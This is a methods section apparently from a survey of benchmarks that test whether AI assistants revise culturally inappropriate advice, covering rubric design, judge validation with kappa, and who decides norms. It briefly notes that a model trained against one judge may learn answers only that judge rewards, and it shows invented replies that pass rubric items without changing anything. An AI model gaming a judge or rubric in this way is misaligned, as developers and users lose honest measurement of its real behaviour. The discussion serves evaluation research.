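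Turn-level scores show when the assistant's behavior changed, but each score combines several requirements, some of which the assistant may have met and others not. Accepting verbal promises is another listed failure in the father's episode. The assistant avoided it from its first reply, when it told him to put everything in writing. Its second reply was therefore right about written terms but wrong about fire safety, and a single score for that turn would hide one of these results. Scoring each constraint separately at every turn where it applies, as Zheng and colleagues do with their anchors, would record both. The fire safety constraint would be marked as broken at turn 2 and kept at turn 3.

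That record is still the same whether the assistant noticed the incense or the father complained about it. The best unit for a test of revision is therefore a constraint at a particular turn, labeled with who raised the problem first. It also takes the most work, because someone has to write the constraints in advance and a judge has to make many more decisions.

Different measures can also rank models differently, and an average score can hide an increase in faults. GPT-5 mini had the highest average quality in CultureConverse, at 4.28, but GPT-5.4 avoided every listed taboo and safety fault in 91.0 percent of episodes, compared with 87.7 percent for GPT-5 mini. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CultureConverse conversations, its average quality in English rose from 3.03 to 3.19, but its share of fault-free episodes fell from 70.2 to 67.4 percent.

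### Turning the suggested measures into rubric items

Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest three checks after a disclosure, which are easy to turn into rubric items for the dinner. But an assistant can pass each check without changing its advice, as the invented replies in the table show.

| Measure | Rubric item | A reply that passes and changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the cue | The reply mentions the fast or the certificate | "With several guests fasting, a warm welcome matters even more. The toast is at six." |
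| Repairs earlier framing | The reply corrects an assumption in the first answer before the user points it out | "I shouldn't have assumed that everyone drinks. Here's the plan again: wine at six, then steak." |
| Stays respectful | The reply describes the guests' practice without judging it | "Ramadan is a time of reflection and generosity. The steak comes with a pepper sauce." |

The second reply passes because *framing* concerns how the assistant presents the guests, and a plan can stay the same after the presentation improves.

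A good reply can also lose points on these items. Suppose an assistant answers the disclosure with "Start at sunset, toast with juice, and serve the chicken." This reply respectfully repairs the whole plan, but it scores two out of three because it never mentions the fast or the certificate. The courteous reply from the start of this subject, which added halal chicken but kept the wine toast at six, also scores two, because it mentions the fast and is respectful but doesn't repair the plan. A rubric with one item each for the time, the wine and the meat would give the short reply three out of three and the courteous reply one.

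The rubric items that score revision should describe the plan. A reference to the cue can help a marker see why the plan changed, but it shouldn't earn points. Respect works better as a condition that every reply must meet, because an insulting reply is unacceptable even if its timetable is good. The rubric also needs an item for what should stay the same, such as the size of the group. Otherwise, an assistant could pass by discarding the plan and starting again.

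"Without further prompting" also needs a definition. The disclosure is itself a kind of prompt, so the phrase has to mean that the user hasn't yet identified the fault. Testers can check this only by reading the simulated user's messages, which vary between runs. In the wedding episode, the simulated user identified the fault before the assistant did, so the repair wouldn't count as unprompted.

Rubric writers should also be careful about how they score an assistant's questions. The instructions for writing CultureConverse's criteria allow at most one condition per stage that requires the assistant to ask a question, on the grounds that most assistants answer directly. This limit keeps the benchmark from being impossibly hard, but it also bases the scoring on how current models behave and restricts the credit an assistant can get for asking a necessary question.

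### How far to trust a model judge

To validate their judge, GPT-5 mini, Tan and colleagues had 42 people from the relevant regions rate 1,250 conversations, with three ratings each. The judge was within one point of the human consensus 90.1 percent of the time, while pairs of human raters were within one point of each other 87.5 percent of the time.

Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. Two people picking scores at random would meet it 52 percent of the time. If every conversation deserved a 3, 4 or 5, a judge that always answered 4 would meet it 100 percent of the time. Many of these conversations probably deserved high scores, because they came from the guided mode, in which the assistant had the taboos and criteria in advance. The benchmark's results come from the unguided mode, where there are more mistakes to find.

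The comparison with people also flatters the judge. An average of three ratings is steadier than a single rating, so anyone looks more accurate against a consensus than against one other person. Human raters differed from each other by 0.727 points on average. If their errors are independent and the consensus is a simple average, a fourth human would differ from it by about

$$0.727\times\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}{2}}\approx 0.59$$

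The judge's average difference was 0.581, so the judge seems about as good as one more human rater.

GPT-5 mini plays the user, judges the conversations and ranks first among the 18 models tested, so its score may be inflated by a bias towards its own answers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They compared 11 candidate judges and 165 panels of three, and found that GPT-5 mini agreed with people more than any other single model and about as well as the best panels. This supports using it as a judge but doesn't show whether it favours its own answers, because a judge can be slightly stricter than people on average, as this one is, and still score its own answers too highly. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is only 0.17 points, so a small bias would be enough to produce it. Having people rate conversations from both models would show whether GPT-5 mini has this bias.

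#### Agreement beyond chance

Simple percentages of agreement are hard to compare, because two judges who fail nearly everything will agree often by accident. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance considerably lowers the agreement figures in *CCBENCH*, where the judge agreed with the two annotators 64 and 62 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 74 percent of the time. The paper gives no kappa for this check, but GPT-5.2's answers met about 29 percent of the criteria when the model could see the earlier conversations. If the judge and the annotators each passed 30 percent, they would agree 58 percent of the time by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.14 for the judge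 and the first annotator, and 0.38 for the two annotators. The sample of 50 answers is too small to be sure that the judge is worse than a person, but it offers little reason to rely on the judge for individual answers.

CulSTAR's validation is more demanding because it concerns single constraints. Three annotators for each of ten languages labelled 894 anchor-turn pairs, deciding whether the anchor applied and, if so, whether the reply kept it. Zheng and colleagues then compared four candidate judges with the annotators' majority labels. The table gives kappa averaged over the languages.

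| Judge | Does the anchor apply? | Kept or broken? | Which of five labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.734 | 0.665 | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.628 | 0.271 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.416 | 0.311 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.093 | 0.289 | 0.160 |

GPT-5 mini agreed closely with people when scoring whole episodes but barely beat chance at deciding whether a constraint applied. Agreement with people on overall quality is therefore no evidence that a judge can tell whether the wine is still in the plan. Testers have to validate a judge on the specific decision they need it to make.

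GPT-5.5 did much better. With all languages pooled, its kappa was 0.737 for whether an anchor applied, 0.729 for whether it was kept or broken, and 0.570 for the five labels. The annotators' agreement among themselves, measured with a version of kappa for three raters, was 0.660, 0.605 and 0.358. The figures for the last two decisions are probably too high for both GPT-5.5 and the annotators, since they cover only pairs that all three annotators considered applicable. When Zheng and colleagues combined the decisions, GPT-5.5 judged about 81 percent of 871 pairs correctly, despite its many false alarms.

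Agreement also varied widely between the languages in the pooled figures. For the kept-or-broken judgment, kappa was 0.928 in Chinese and Tamil but 0.378 in Vietnamese, where the human annotators hardly agreed with each other either. The English kappa of 0.519 comes from only 13 pairs, although half of CulSTAR's evaluation is in English.

#### What judge errors do to a difference

Imperfect judges are less of a problem for the gain and the cost than for raw scores. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of the plans that deserve to pass and 20 percent of those that don't. If it makes these errors equally often in every version of the conversation, each difference shrinks to

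$$(0.9-0.2)\times\text{true difference}$$

Assistant A's gain would appear as 35 points instead of 50, and its loss as about 13 instead of 18. Both would shrink but keep the same direction.

The judge's errors distort the comparison when they occur more often in one version than in another. A judge that tends to pass any reply that mentions Ramadan kindly will pass too many replies after a disclosure but not after a remark about the river, which inflates the gain. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the judge only the final plan and the facts about the guests, without the conversation. They can also plant faults, for example by putting the wine back into a corrected plan, and count how many the judge catches.

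Developers who train a model against a judge should test it with a different judge, because the model may learn to give answers that only the training judge scores highly. Zheng and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 to reward CulSTAR during training and GPT-5.5 to score its anchors.

### Who decides what is appropriate

All these checks measure agreement with people, but people disagree about manners. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) account for this disagreement in their scoring. They argue that a benchmark should accept a range of plausible replies, a principle they call *subjective correctness*.

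Their benchmark has 48 short conversations, one for each combination of six situations, such as offering food or giving criticism, and eight relationships, such as boss and employee. Each offers five replies with the same content in different styles, for example from proud to humble. The researchers asked 24 people, three from each of eight countries, to choose the most appropriate reply by their own norms. For each country, the accepted range is

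$$\mu\pm0.674\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average choice and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the choices vary. If choices followed a bell curve, this range would cover the middle half. A model is correct if its choice falls in the range after rounding.

Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were correct 64 percent of the time on average for the United States and the Netherlands, and 49 percent for India. The prompt names the culture before the model gives its only answer, so this tests adapting. The researchers conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. That may be true, but countries whose raters disagreed more have wider ranges of correct answers, which makes it easier for models to be correct there. In the paper's example, a range of 1.25 to 2.67 makes three of the five replies correct, so a model choosing at random would be correct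 60 percent of the time.

A range is also suitable only when opinions cluster around a middle. If two raters choose reply 1 and the third chooses reply 5, the formula accepts replies 1 to 4. It rejects the reply that one of the three people preferred and accepts three that nobody chose. People could easily split this way over whether colleagues should drink wine beside guests who don't drink, and a compromise would please neither side. For such items, a list of the answers people gave is more useful than an average.

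AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, found similar shortcuts in a review of 20 well-known benchmarks. They identify six:

- drawing material from online platforms whose users are mostly Western and urban
- treating countries as cultures
- letting a few annotators stand for a whole group
- reducing moral judgement to survey scales
- assuming that members of a culture agree
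- removing the context from a situation

They add that using language models as cultural judges without outside validation makes the problem with annotators worse.

The review is more useful as a list of warnings than as a count. The researchers picked the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that the selection is representative. Their summary table has 21 entries and doesn't always match the text. For instance, they criticise the bias benchmark BBQ in the text for lacking context, but mark it in the table as free of that fault. Their warning about annotators, however, applies to every benchmark in this section. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that they had three raters per country, and Zheng and colleagues had three per language. Tan and colleagues did better with 42 raters, but their benchmark covers 58 identities, so some identities probably had no rater of their own.

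#### The case for community participation

AlKhamissi and colleagues want to involve communities before rating starts. Members would help choose the scenarios, check the rubric against local interpretations, and identify disputed norms. Annotators could record doubts and reasons instead of having to choose a single answer, and the benchmark's developers would document how they settled on its categories. Nejadgholi and colleagues also recommend partnering with communities, especially for languages with little training data, and using evaluators with lived experience of the culture.

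One of CultureConverse's rules shows what this could add. In one scenario, a Singaporean is cooking for a client from Kelantan, in Malaysia. The assistant should infer from the place name and other hints that the client is probably Muslim. It fails part of the test if it asks directly about the client's religion instead of checking his diet indirectly. This may be good etiquette, but a language model wrote the rule and another automated check approved it. People from Kelantan could explain whether the question would offend, and whether it matters that the assistant is asking the host and not the guest. Their answer affects how revision should be scored, because the rule penalises a question that might be necessary. Tan and colleagues suggest regional review panels for future versions.

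Participation is slow, and the most confident members can dominate a panel, in which case a few people would again represent everyone. AlKhamissi and colleagues also offer no evidence that benchmarks built this way would rank models differently.

A test of revision relies less on a panel's judgment than most cultural benchmarks do, because the user supplies many of the relevant facts. The user says whether the guests are fasting, and anyone can look up the time of sunset. The panel is needed for questions the user left open, such as whether to toast with wine. If 70 of 100 Muslims consulted didn't mind colleagues drinking at the table and 30 did, the rubric could accept a reply that either asks the host or suggests a toast without alcohol. It would fail a reply that claims all Muslims mind or that none do.
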